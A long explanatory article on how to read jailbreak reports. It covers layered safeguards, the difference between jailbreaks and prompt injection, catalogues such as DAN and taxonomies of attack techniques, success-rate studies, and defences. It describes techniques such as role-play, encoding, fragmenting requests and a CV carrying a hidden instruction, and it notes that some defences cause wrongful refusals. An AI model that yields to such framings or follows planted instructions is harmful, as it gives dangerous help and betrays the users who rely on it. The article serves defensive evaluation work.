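# Reporting jailbreak evidence and linking it to attacker access and impact

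## What a jailbreak report claims

Saying that an AI model was jailbroken means, at least, that someone's prompts made it do something its safeguards should have prevented. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn many things that have both harmless and harmful uses, and developers add safeguards to prevent the harmful ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues, describes some early attempts to get round these safeguards that did little more than ask OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to play a character without rules. Both defences and attacks have improved since then. By December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models by attacking them, had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

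The statement that a model was jailbroken can truthfully describe very different events. One person types an odd request into a chat window and gets an answer that any search engine would also have given. Another downloads a model and removes its refusals at home. A team of specialists spends a working day on a closed commercial system and finds a method that gets it to answer a whole field of dangerous questions. To judge the claim, a reader needs to know which safeguards failed, for whom and on how many requests, and whether the answers would have helped someone who meant harm.

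### Safeguards work in layers

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. On a well-defended commercial service, a request has to get past several safeguards. The provider decides who may hold an account and which version of the model each account can use. A classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for harmful material, checks the request. The main model may then refuse, because its developer trained it on examples of refusals. If it answers, another classifier can check the answer and cut it off. Later, automated systems or staff search the logs for patterns of misuse and can close accounts.

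Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes such measures as complementary, mostly because each one is unreliable alone. Further training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo a model's refusal training. A classifier can miss a harmful task when no single message in it looks harmful. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar combination of trained refusals, classifiers, detection after the fact, and a stricter boundary for accounts that the company judges to be higher-risk.

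The layers give less protection together if they fail on the same requests. Suppose a classifier misses one harmful request in ten and the model behind it answers one in ten. One request in a hundred gets through if the two failures are unrelated, but one in ten gets through if the same requests defeat both. The US standards agency NIST (2025) warns that detection systems may share failures with the models they watch. AISI points to a different gap, in which a capable model understands a language or an encoding that the weaker classifier does not.

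A jailbreak report has to name the layer of protection that failed. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) run against the main model without its production safeguards, and OpenAI states that they measure only one layer. In cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, against 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training methods for the gain, so the figure describes the model layer, and the remaining 8.5 percent is not the chance that a customer gets harmful help. Testing one layer at a time helps locate the weak component, but the Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the combination as well. It also notes that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, so a jailbreak found under those conditions is deliberately pessimistic evidence.

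### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Jailbreaking and prompt injection both work through text, and writers often use the names interchangeably. The attacks differ most clearly in who carries them out. NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct attack by the system's primary user, meant to get around restrictions on what the model will output. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants hostile text in a document or web page that the model will read while working for someone else.

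In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve the application. The candidate never directly accesses the recruiter's system, and the recruiter, who asked for nothing forbidden, is the victim. The attack can work because a language model receives instructions and data as one run of text, with no firm boundary between them.

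Usage is still unsettled. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and in *Adversarial Machine Learning* he faulted an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy for filing jailbreaks under injection. *AI Insights*, a UK government guide updated in March 2026, draws a different distinction, in which jailbreaking seeks access to a model's internal workings and injection manipulates its output. That fits badly with the guide's own description of jailbreaking as a way past safety mechanisms, since getting past them also changes the output. Jailbreaking and injection can overlap too, because planted text can use a jailbreak technique.

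The distinction between jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections matters most when someone quotes a test result. OpenAI reports them under separate headings, and in one internal test Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect injections. That result is good news for a customer whose AI agent reads strangers' emails, but it doesn't measure what the customer could get out of the model by attacking it.

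### Request, technique, prompt and answer

Xu and colleagues formally define the parts of a jailbreak. The attacker starts with a harmful request *h* that the model would normally refuse. A technique *T*, a reusable way of rewording or reframing requests, turns it into a prompt *p* = *T*(*h*). The model *M* returns an answer *a* = *M*(*p*). A judge, human or automated, then decides whether *a* fulfils the intent of *h*. The judge compares *a* with *h* and ignores *p*, because the technique may have changed the wording so much that the intent no longer shows.

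Jailbreak reports are misleading when they confuse prompts with techniques. Applying one technique to fifty requests produces fifty prompts, and reporting these as "fifty jailbreaks" counts the same weakness fifty times. A developer can also block a published prompt without stopping the technique behind it.

The formal definition also requires that the model would have refused *h* when asked plainly, a condition that reporters easily skip. AISI found that some systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak, so a tester who never tries the plain request cannot tell whether the technique did anything. The judge in this scheme returns only yes or no on whether the answer serves the request, and an answer can look as if it does and still be wrong.

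### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Developers give classifiers a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses this margin to sort jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests in the margin, or sometimes requests of ambiguous intent. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one or a few specific harmful behaviours, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them.

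These labels mix two measurements, how harmful the unblocked behaviour is ("minor") and how much of it there is ("narrow" and "universal"). For example, a technique that unblocked everything in the safety margin and nothing beyond it would be broad but still minor.

"Universal" also needs a threshold, and testers choose different ones. AISI calls an attack universal if it works across a range of malicious requests on a given model, and looks for answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on a classifier system, used a stricter working test, which required the attack to get answers to all eight target queries, each comparable in detail to an undefended model's. No one managed this in more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the system. That is strong evidence against a jailbreak that works on every query, but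 it doesn't rule out one that works on seven of the eight, or any number of narrower ones.

A technique can be called universal without working on every model. NIST uses a separate term, "transferable", for attacks that carry over from the model on which someone found them to other models.

### What the attacker can touch

The meaning of a jailbreak finding depends on the access the technique needs. That access may be to an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model; to fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples; or to the weights, the numbers that make up the model.

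| Access level | What an attacker can do | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Type messages, add files, try again | Run every layer, watch the account and close it |
| API | Automate large numbers of attempts, write the surrounding instructions, sometimes adjust how the model chooses its words | Limit queries, run classifiers, monitor, though some interfaces lack some safeguards |
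| Fine-tuning | Train the model on new examples, which can wear away its refusals | Screen users and training data, keep classifiers on the result |
| Downloaded weights | Remove refusals, switch off classifiers, work unobserved | Very little after release; it cannot recall or patch the copies |

NIST groups the top two rows as query access and the bottom two as model control. Most of the published attacks that Xu and colleagues tabulate need only query access, so anyone with an account can use them. The word "jailbreak" is much less informative for downloaded weights. AISI notes that basic techniques easily remove trained-in refusals from such models, so it is much more useful to ask what the models can do than whether someone can get them to comply.

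The table is not enough by itself, for two reasons. First, finding a technique may take more access than using it. Attackers can develop prompts on an open model, to which they have full access, and some of those prompts also work on closed models through an ordinary API. Second, several products can use the same model. Anthropic released one underlying model as Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. A report that names only "the model" omits which of these the attacker faced.

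### From prompt to harm

Between a successful prompt and an injured party lie five links, and different kinds of evidence test different ones.

1. The safeguard fails. Catalogues of prompts and techniques show that this has happened somewhere. Benchmarks measure how often, usually as an attack success rate, the share of attempts or requests that worked. Expert testing shows what it costs a skilled attacker, and repair experiments help to show why the safeguard failed.
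2. The answer is correct. AISI attaches a caution to its own attack results: compliance may not indicate risk, because it does not capture whether the information is accurate or within a novice's reach. Tests of usefulness, such as grading by specialists, bear on this link.
3. The answer adds to what the attacker could already do. This addition is called uplift, and researchers can measure it by comparing people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools. It was also a central issue in the 2026 dispute over Fable 5, where weaker models could reproduce what the reported bypass had yielded.
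4. The attacker can act on the answer. That takes some mix of skill, money, time, materials and a reachable target. Threat models, which state who the attacker is and what they have and want, make these assumptions explicit so that others can check them.
5. Harm follows. Records of real misuse are the only direct evidence here, and they are patchy, since providers see their own customers and nobody keeps logs of what people do with downloaded weights.

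The third link can change even when the model stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, using the example of Log4Shell, a grave flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the finding would have been serious. The same finding today would give zero uplift, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

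The fourth link can also change. In AISI's internal studies, novices who could consult a language model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. So even if a threat model counts an attacker's lack of skill as a barrier, the language model may supply the missing skill.

The probability that an attempt ends in harm is the product of the probabilities of the five links, each conditional on the links before it. A 90 percent success rate at the first link adds almost no risk if the answers provide nothing beyond what a web search would. But a 1 percent rate can matter a great deal if the attacker can automate attempts and needs only one correct answer. The chain fits best when the model supplies knowledge or working code for a later act. With harassment or abusive material, the output is already most of the harm, so the middle links matter little.

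### An invented report, worked through

Suppose a security firm announces that it jailbroke Larch, an imaginary commercial model, and that Larch helped it write malicious software. The announcement supports part of the first link, that the model produced something the firm regards as forbidden. A reader can't tell from it whether the jailbreak was minor, narrow or universal, whether Larch's classifiers were running, whether the software worked, or whether the firm could have gotten the same code from a free model.

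Now let the firm fill in the record.

- Access: an ordinary paid API account, with all of Larch's production safeguards on.
- Attempts: the testers wrote ten harmful requests and first asked each one plainly. Larch answered one and refused nine. They then applied one technique to those nine, twenty times each, 180 attempts in all.
- Scope: twelve attempts produced an answer, and all twelve fell on the same three requests.
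- Answer quality: independent specialists judged the answers to two of the three requests correct and complete. The answers to the third contained a fault that would have stopped the code from running, and that only an expert would have noticed.
- Baseline: a free, downloadable model gave an equally good answer to one of the two when asked plainly.

The first link now holds for three of the nine requests, at a rate of about 7 percent of attempts, against the full set of safeguards. The plain request that Larch answered shows a gap in its refusals and is not evidence that the technique works. The second link holds for two of those three requests, and only one remains after comparison with the baseline. The firm therefore has a narrow harmful jailbreak with demonstrated uplift on a single request, which is a much smaller but much better supported claim than the announcement suggested.

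The fourth link remains untested because the firm's staff were professionals, and nobody observed a less skilled person trying to turn the answer into an attack. If Larch's provider had suspended the account after the fortieth attempt, that would belong in the record too, because an attacker would then need more accounts to finish. If the firm had used downloaded weights instead, the provider would have had no account to suspend and no way to fix the copies already downloaded.

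## Catalogues of jailbreak prompts and techniques

Some jailbreak catalogues collect the exact prompts that people post or submit, while others sort techniques into classes. Figures such as "1,405 jailbreaks" and "17 mechanisms" are therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows what the compilers counted as one item.

### Prompts from online communities

In the best-known early collection, *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, roughly ChatGPT's first year. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They classed 1,405 of the prompts, about 9 percent, as jailbreaks, mostly because the people who posted them had tagged them that way. As a check, three people independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed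 almost perfectly on which were jailbreak attempts, but the check did not cover whether the attempts worked.

The researchers compared every pair of prompts by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. They linked the pairs that were similar enough and ran a clustering algorithm on the links, which produced 131 groups of texts, called "communities". This method groups copies and edited versions of a text, but it separates prompts that use the same technique in different words. The researchers then read the eleven largest groups and named them by hand, following no single principle. "Toxic" describes the style of the answers, "Start Prompt" describes a feature of the prompt, and "Virtualization" describes the fictional world where the prompt places the model.

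About nine in ten groups held fewer than nine prompts, and these spread to an average of two sources over 42 days. The larger groups reached an average of seven sources over 208 days. The oldest of these larger groups grew from DAN, short for "do anything now", a prompt that asks ChatGPT to play a character free of its rules. DAN appeared on Reddit on January 8, 2023, and its close variants stopped spreading that October. These periods run from the first posting to the last, so they measure how long people kept sharing the prompts, which may be longer or shorter than the time the prompts worked.

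The team also tested 55 of the prompts, five from each of the eleven large groups, on 390 questions, 30 on each of 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. Repeating each combination five times gave 107,250 samples. On GPT-3.5, the average attack success rate was 68.5 percent, and the best prompt reached 99.8 percent. But GPT-3.5 also answered 41 percent of the questions without a jailbreak prompt. The jailbreaks raised the rate for illegal activity from 5 to 52 percent but lowered it for political lobbying from 97 to 90 percent, mainly because some prompts were poorly suited to the question and themselves triggered refusals.

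Popularity only weakly predicted success. A random sample of 129 prompts from the smaller groups worked 64 percent of the time, almost as often as the popular ones.

In November 2023 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-3.5, and the average for the large groups fell to 10 percent. The model even refused a simple sum that the researchers put inside one of the blocked prompts, which suggests that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves. Light changes to the wording raised the best prompt from 48 percent back up to 86 percent, so the safeguard had blocked the specific wording more effectively than the underlying techniques.

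### A tree with one place for each attack

Taxonomies are meant to group differently worded prompts by what they have in common. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, released one called Jailbreak 0.7 in February 2026 as groundwork for a later benchmark. It justifies the work by arguing that informal collections lean towards well-publicised styles such as role-play. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that a system can then seem more robust just because the testers changed their set of attacks.

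Jailbreak 0.7 covers attacks that a user can make in a single text message without access to the model's internals. It excludes longer conversations, attacks across languages, indirect prompt injection and tampering with training. It sorts the attacks it covers into a tree of four families, eight categories and seventeen "leaves", the most specific classes.

| Family | What the attacker manipulates | How the family divides |
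|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | The surface wording, while keeping the meaning | Edits for one prompt; edits meant for reuse |
| Encoding abuse | The way the text is represented or packaged | Encoding tricks; wrappers and schemas |
| Overt carriers | The rules or role that the model should follow | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
| Composition and ordering | The arrangement of material within the message | Misleading context; assembly from fragments |

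In the perturbation family, for example, the leaves for edits to one prompt are changes to individual characters and rewording of phrases. The leaves for reusable edits are triggers, which are pieces of text that attackers find by systematic search and can attach to many requests, and paraphrases that carry over from one setting to another.

Four rules decide where an attack goes:

- Labellers sort it by how the attacker manipulates the prompt, and ignore the kind of harm requested.
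- Each branching point uses a single criterion.
- Every prompt gets exactly one leaf, and if it mixes techniques, the dominant one decides.
- If no technique clearly dominates, the prompt stays out of the taxonomy for now.

To build the tree, the team searched academic databases and practitioners' lists for work from 2015 to 2025, drafted a hierarchy and tried to place every attack they had found. When an attack fitted two leaves, they sharpened the definitions, and if that failed, they split or merged classes. They continued until every attack had exactly one place, so the neat fit isn't independent evidence that jailbreaks come in seventeen kinds.

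The project's classes, which it calls "mechanisms", are ways of manipulating a prompt. A labeller assigns them from visible features of the text, without examining why the safeguard failed. In *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, Zhou, Sun and Meng criticise existing taxonomies in general for concentrating on methods of manipulation and neglecting underlying mechanisms.

The tree also gives each mechanism a prevalence value, which *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines as the mechanism's relative share of the evidence used to build the taxonomy. A high value means that the collected papers and reports describe many attacks of that type. The value doesn't measure how many users try the attack or how often it succeeds. Heavy press coverage can also lead the project to add an attack to the collection, although the project records such cases separately.

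### Seven families and a student challenge

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, also set out to sort techniques by mechanism, but they allowed several labels per conversation. They tried the scheme on attacks by 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome. Each student had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, and the students wrote mostly in Italian. The nine tasks ranged from drawing out biased or harmful statements to making the model reveal a hidden word. The attacks succeeded in 185 of 1,364 conversations (13.6 percent).

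| Label | What the attacker does | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Feeds false premises, examples or gradual escalation into the conversation | 198 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Gives the model a role, or the request a harmless-looking setting | 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | Uses arguments, authority, emotion or pressure | 250 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | Distracts the model or breaks the task into pieces | 289 | 13.1% |
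| Goal conflict | Sets another instruction against the safety rules | 624 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special access or an unrestricted mode | 100 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the wording | 139 | 9.4% |
| Automatic attacks (outside the seven families) | Reuses a trigger that earlier researchers found by computer | 51 | 23.5% |
| No technique | Asks plainly | 110 | 6.4% |

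The seven family counts add up to 2,296, far more than the number of conversations, and their successes add up to 311. One successful conversation could raise the rates of two or three families at once, so the 17.2 percent for data poisoning partly reflects other techniques students used in the same conversations. One task, getting round an arbitrary restriction, had a success rate of 48 percent, and a family that students used on that task would look more effective than it was. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about other models, and even about the same model on other tasks.

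Also, some of the tasks are jailbreaks only in a loose sense. A model that reveals a hidden word has broken an instruction from whoever set up the application, but the word itself may be harmless.

The researchers then tested whether the taxonomy helps a model detect jailbreaks. They showed GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreaks and asked whether the user was attempting one. It recognised 66 percent without the taxonomy and 78 percent with it. GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques, and even with the taxonomy it found only about a quarter of the correct family labels on average. The test contained no harmless conversations, so the extra detections may have come with more false alarms.

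### Labelling the parts of an attack

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *PIAtlas*, go further and label pieces of text within an attack. Their subject is prompt injection, and they leave out dedicated jailbreak benchmarks, but many constructions appear in both kinds of attack. They start by holding the attacker's request fixed and asking what else in the text could change. Their answer has six parts, and each part defines a class:

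- the instruction itself (instruction manipulation)
- where the text appears to come from (structural spoofing)
- how easily a reader or filter can make it out (obfuscation)
- the reason to comply (social engineering)
- the situation or role (scenario framing)
- the form of the response (output coercion)

A labeller marks the shortest stretch of text that changes one of these parts. For example, a claim of authority in ordinary prose counts as social engineering, while text formatted to imitate a system message counts as structural spoofing. An attack that uses both gets both labels.

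The pair merged twenty public datasets into a corpus of 444,498 distinct attack instructions and had a language model label 8,663 of them, quoting the words that supported each label. On a sample of 300, the model's classes closely matched those the first author had assigned without seeing the model's labels, with an agreement score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The median benchmark attack combined two classes and three techniques, and only 38 percent of benchmark attacks belonged to a single class.

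Damianakis and Psounis also mapped 1,488 categories from 44 older schemes onto their six classes, and none required a seventh. This is good evidence that the six classes cover what earlier compilers had noticed. But the mapping can't reveal an attack that all 44 schemes missed, and it is fairly easy to fit a category into a class as broad as "the reason to comply".

Applying the PIAtlas rules to other lists splits some classes and merges others. Jailbreak 0.7 puts direct overrides and role-play in one family, overt carriers, whereas PIAtlas files overrides under instruction manipulation and personas under scenario framing. PIAtlas merges "many-shot" attacks, which supply many examples of a model complying, with forged records of a model's reasoning. Both become fabricated conversation turns, a technique within structural spoofing. Giarrusso and colleagues map three older labels from three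 different papers, "cognitive hacking", "pretending" and "virtualization", to their impersonation family.

### One prompt, several classes

DAN is a useful test of these schemes because nearly everyone in the field knows it. Its widely shared version gives the model a character to play and discourages refusals, so a labeller could classify it by at least two features. The table shows how four schemes classify DAN and two other techniques. The PIAtlas entry for DAN comes from applying PIAtlas's published tests to those two features.

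| Technique | Xu and colleagues | Maple, Tapwal and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues | Damianakis and Psounis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Strategy | Overt carriers | Impersonation and goal conflict | Scenario framing and output coercion |
| Gradual escalation over several turns | Multi-round | Out of scope | Data poisoning | Social engineering |
| Meaningless text found by automated search | Logprob | Perturbation | Encoding and obfuscation, or automatic attacks | Obfuscation |

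Some of the disagreement arises because the labels describe different aspects of an attack. Xu and colleagues use "logprob" for attacks guided by diagnostic signals from a model, such as the probabilities it gives to words. That label describes how the attacker found the text, while "obfuscation" describes the text itself, so both can be right for the same attack. Other differences are in vocabulary. Giarrusso and colleagues use "data poisoning" to mean steering a conversation, while Maple, Tapwal and colleagues use it to mean corrupting the training data, which they exclude.

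Xu and colleagues and the MLCommons team both classify prompts that mix techniques by their dominant mechanism. This suits a benchmark because giving each attack one label prevents double counting and lets two organisations compare their results class by class. But the label doesn't record the prompt's other techniques. Suppose a test set files a prompt under role-play because it gives the model a character, though it also encodes the request. If the developer then improves the model's handling of encoded text and the prompt stops working, the reported success rate for role-play falls, even though giving the model a character works as well as before. The rule excluding prompts with no dominant technique also removes some of the most thoroughly mixed attacks from the test.

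Other projects label attacks along several dimensions. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) gives each attack one label for how its prompts are generated and refined and another for how they package the harmful intent. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, describes 22 attack families along six axes, including where the hostile influence enters and which component it targets. Multiple labels preserve more information but leave fewer examples for each combination, so success rates by combination are less certain.

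### What the counts support

Catalogues are most useful for planning and describing tests. A tester can use one to state which techniques a test included and left out, as long as the statement names the catalogue, because a test could include every category in one catalogue and only a small fraction of the leaves in another. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of attacks on language models with 507 leaves, built from 932 studies. This taxonomy has about thirty times as many leaves as Jailbreak 0.7, with a broader scope and finer divisions, and 106 of its leaves come from reasoning about possible threats rather than from collected examples.

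Dated collections also show trends in jailbreak posting. Shen and colleagues found that websites supplied more than 75 percent of new jailbreak prompts from September 2023 onward, whereas Reddit and Discord had led before then. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79 percent did so only once, which suggests that most were amateurs and a few were persistent authors. However, prompts can be slow to reach public collections. One group of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites, apparently because its users had asked others not to spread it.

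A catalogue entry doesn't establish that the attack works now or ever worked. The PIAtlas corpus includes the full sets of submissions from public competitions, and in two of these competitions only about 2 percent of the distinct submissions succeeded.

How often a technique appears in a catalogue is also a poor guide to what attackers choose. Damianakis and Psounis compared benchmark attacks with a sample from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a live defence and could adapt as they went. The competitors favoured mechanisms that the benchmarks underrepresented. Because the sample comes from a competition, it is only indirect evidence about real misuse.

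A technique's class also doesn't indicate how dangerous it is. Jailbreak 0.7 deliberately separates attacks from hazards, because one technique can serve many kinds of request. In tests by Shen and colleagues, the topics with the highest success rates across six models were political lobbying, legal opinions and pornography. A prompt that worked only for those topics would be in the same class as a similar prompt that produced working malware.

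## Why prompt families say little about repair

A developer who hears that its model fails on role-play prompts knows roughly what to search for in the logs, but not what to change. The weakness may lie in the main model's training or in a classifier, and the role-play may not be what made the prompt work. To choose a repair, the developer needs some idea of the mechanism (the reason the safeguard failed), and prompts that look alike can work for different reasons.

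### Two causes, many families

The best-known account of these reasons comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who proposed two causes.

One cause of jailbreaks is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. If the prompt contains several instructions that a refusal would break, the model may follow them instead of refusing. Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models will fix this, because even safety training typically penalises a model for moving too far from its original text-predicting behaviour.

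The other is mismatched generalisation, where safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do. A model learns most of its abilities from a vast and varied body of text, but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. GPT-4, for instance, could read a common text encoding, and it answered some encoded requests that it refused in plain English. The attack failed on the weaker GPT-3.5 because it mostly couldn't follow the encoded requests. A more capable model can therefore have weaknesses that its predecessor lacked.

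Mismatched generalisation alone can produce several prompt families. Wei and colleagues use it to explain attacks that encode a request, swap sensitive words for synonyms or split them into fragments. The MLCommons tree would put these attacks in three families, so a developer working from it might plan three repairs for the same gap in training.

Prompts in the same family can also work through either cause. DAN, a role-play prompt, exploits competing objectives by giving dense instructions on how to play the character. Another role-play prompt might work because it asks for the answer in an unusual format, which Wei and colleagues list among the things safety training tends to miss. Adding refusals in that format to the training data could stop the second prompt without affecting DAN.

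Their tests show how much one family can vary. They tried the attacks on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing and counted any on-topic answer as a success.

| Attack | Success on GPT-4 | Success on Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Popular role-play prompt A | 75% | 0% |
| Popular role-play prompt B | 53% | 0% |
| Popular role-play prompt C | 50% | 9% |
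| Popular role-play prompt D | 0% | 0% |
| Text encoding | 34% | 38% |
| Distracting extra requests | 44% | 47% |
| Largest combination of simple techniques | 94% | 81% |

There was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and the low scores for role-play attacks suggest that the training worked. But as a repair, it was both too broad and too narrow. Claude also refused a harmless request when the researchers put it inside the role-play prompts, and at least one of the attacks they tried still succeeded for each of the 32 harmful requests.

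Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect these models' weights or training data, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. Their best evidence comes from changing one part of an attack at a time. On GPT-4, an attack that dictated an agreeable opening for the answer worked on 22 percent of requests, but on only 6 percent when they replaced that opening with a neutral greeting. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for such failures as "insufficiently understood".

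Combined attacks make the causes especially hard to separate. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested three techniques on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. One technique alone succeeded in one of seven harm categories, and adding a second raised that to five. They concluded that the model had learned to refuse the techniques separately but not together, which would be mismatched generalisation. However, one of the two techniques presented the request as educational, which they themselves give as an example of competing objectives.

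The cause can still affect which repair to make first. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that many attacks based on mismatched generalisation produced worse answers than their refusal rates suggested, probably because models perform worse in ciphers and less common languages. This effect may shrink as models improve.

### The layer that failed

The name of a prompt family doesn't identify which safeguard failed. If a role-play prompt encodes a harmful request and gets an encoded answer from a service with several safeguards, all of them must have missed the attack, possibly for different reasons.

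| Layer | Why it might miss the attack | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | It cannot decode the request | Use a classifier that can |
| Refusal training | The examples were all in plain language | Add encoded examples, both harmful and harmless |
| Output classifier | It sees only the encoded answer | Also check the model's reasoning or internal activity |
| Monitoring | It judges each request alone | Examine related requests together |

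*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the nonprofit FAR.AI, recommends most of these repairs. It points out that a model's hidden reasoning may reveal that it is complying even when the visible answer is in code. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) discusses the monitoring gap, in which a classifier that checks one request at a time cannot detect that someone is making a long series of similar attempts.

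*DoubtProbe* (2026) sorts attacks by what a defence would have to detect. Some attacks visibly manipulate the text's structure. Others read as coherent prose and change how the model interprets the request. A safeguard that relies on a model's own reading of the prompt can fail against this second type in the same way as the model it protects. Role-play prompts can be of either type, so the same family may require a filter in one case and a better judge in another.

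Developers often prefer to repair a classifier even when the weakness is in the main model. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, but they can update a separate classifier every week. Anthropic, for example, added a classifier to Fable 5 after a reported bypass. The underlying model still has the weakness, so any product that runs it without the new classifier remains exposed.

### Testing whether a repair carries over

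Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a developer could block an attack after seeing only a few examples of it. They used six attack strategies, including ciphers and gradual escalation over several turns. For each strategy, a language model made up to 1,000 attempts to generate new variants of the observed examples. The researchers built five defences from this material. The most effective was an input classifier that they fine-tuned on the variants and on harmless requests.

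The researchers tested the defences on new requests that used the same version of each strategy, and on a version the defences had not seen. For ciphers, the seen version used two encodings and the unseen version used a third. With one example per strategy, the best defence cut attack success by 99.6 percent on seen versions and 93.6 percent on unseen ones, averaged over GPT-4o and two smaller models. Nobody had to work out why each attack succeeded, which is strong evidence that a developer can sometimes repair a weakness without a diagnosis. However, the defence learned from actual prompts and could not have learned from a family name alone.

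A defence that matched patterns in the text cut attack success on seen versions more than fifteenfold after one example, but it deteriorated much more than the trained classifier on unseen versions. A developer who retested only the original attack could easily have chosen the wrong defence.

Peng and colleagues used real ChatGPT queries to measure how the defences affected ordinary users, and the best defence raised refusals only slightly. The test was fairly easy because filters had already removed inappropriate queries from the collection, and the classifier had trained on harmless queries from the same source, which the researchers thought partly explained the good result. They also chose the unseen versions of the attacks, and an attacker who knew the defence might choose more effective ones.

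*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic now uses the method in production, as part of the safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3. The paper also shows that attackers can corrupt the repair process through the examples it learns from, so a developer has to vet those examples.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied changes that real users had made. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023 and sorted them by date. A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. Retraining it weekly on its own labels cut the share it missed from 4 percent to 0.3 percent, while it wrongly flagged one harmless query in a thousand.

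This works only while attacks change gradually, because a detector that misses a completely new attack also labels it harmless. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system that identifies jailbreaks by their effect. It separates the suspected technique from the request, attaches the technique to other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. The system missed 4.1 percent of jailbreaks and raised more false alarms, but caught some new attacks that the first detector missed. Their data covered single messages written by people, and they assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector.

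Some newer defences seem to work across prompt families because they act on something different attacks have in common inside the model. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that relate parts of a text to one another. The researchers trained separate versions on plain harmful requests, on jailbreaks written by people and on jailbreaks found by computer search. The version trained only on plain requests still rejected 96.4 percent of attacks on average, compared with 96.6 percent for a version trained on all three.

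*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports a similar result for models that take both images and text. A defence built from 50 jailbroken and 50 refused examples in one category worked about as well on four other categories as the standard version did. If such results hold against attackers who adapt, a developer could make some repairs without naming the prompt family.

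*AttentionSwitch* also shows that the measured rate of wrongful refusals depends on which harmless requests are tested. The version trained on plain requests let through 98.5 percent of benign requests on one measure but wrongly refused 10.3 percent on a separate measure of over-refusal. Quoting only the first figure would suggest that the repair causes almost no wrongful refusals.

A repair may also fit one model better than another. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used 82 models, tuning defences on some and trying them on others. Defences taken from the model with the most similar answers worked better than those taken from a model by the same company. Even a well-tested repair therefore needs retesting when the developer moves it to a new model.

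### Old attacks on new models

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) describes a known jailbreak that was left unrepaired in a model's successor. Someone had published the jailbreak on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The FAR.AI team tried it, unchanged, on the next model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. V4-Pro had refused every harmful request the team made plainly, but it answered all of them when the team used the old jailbreak.

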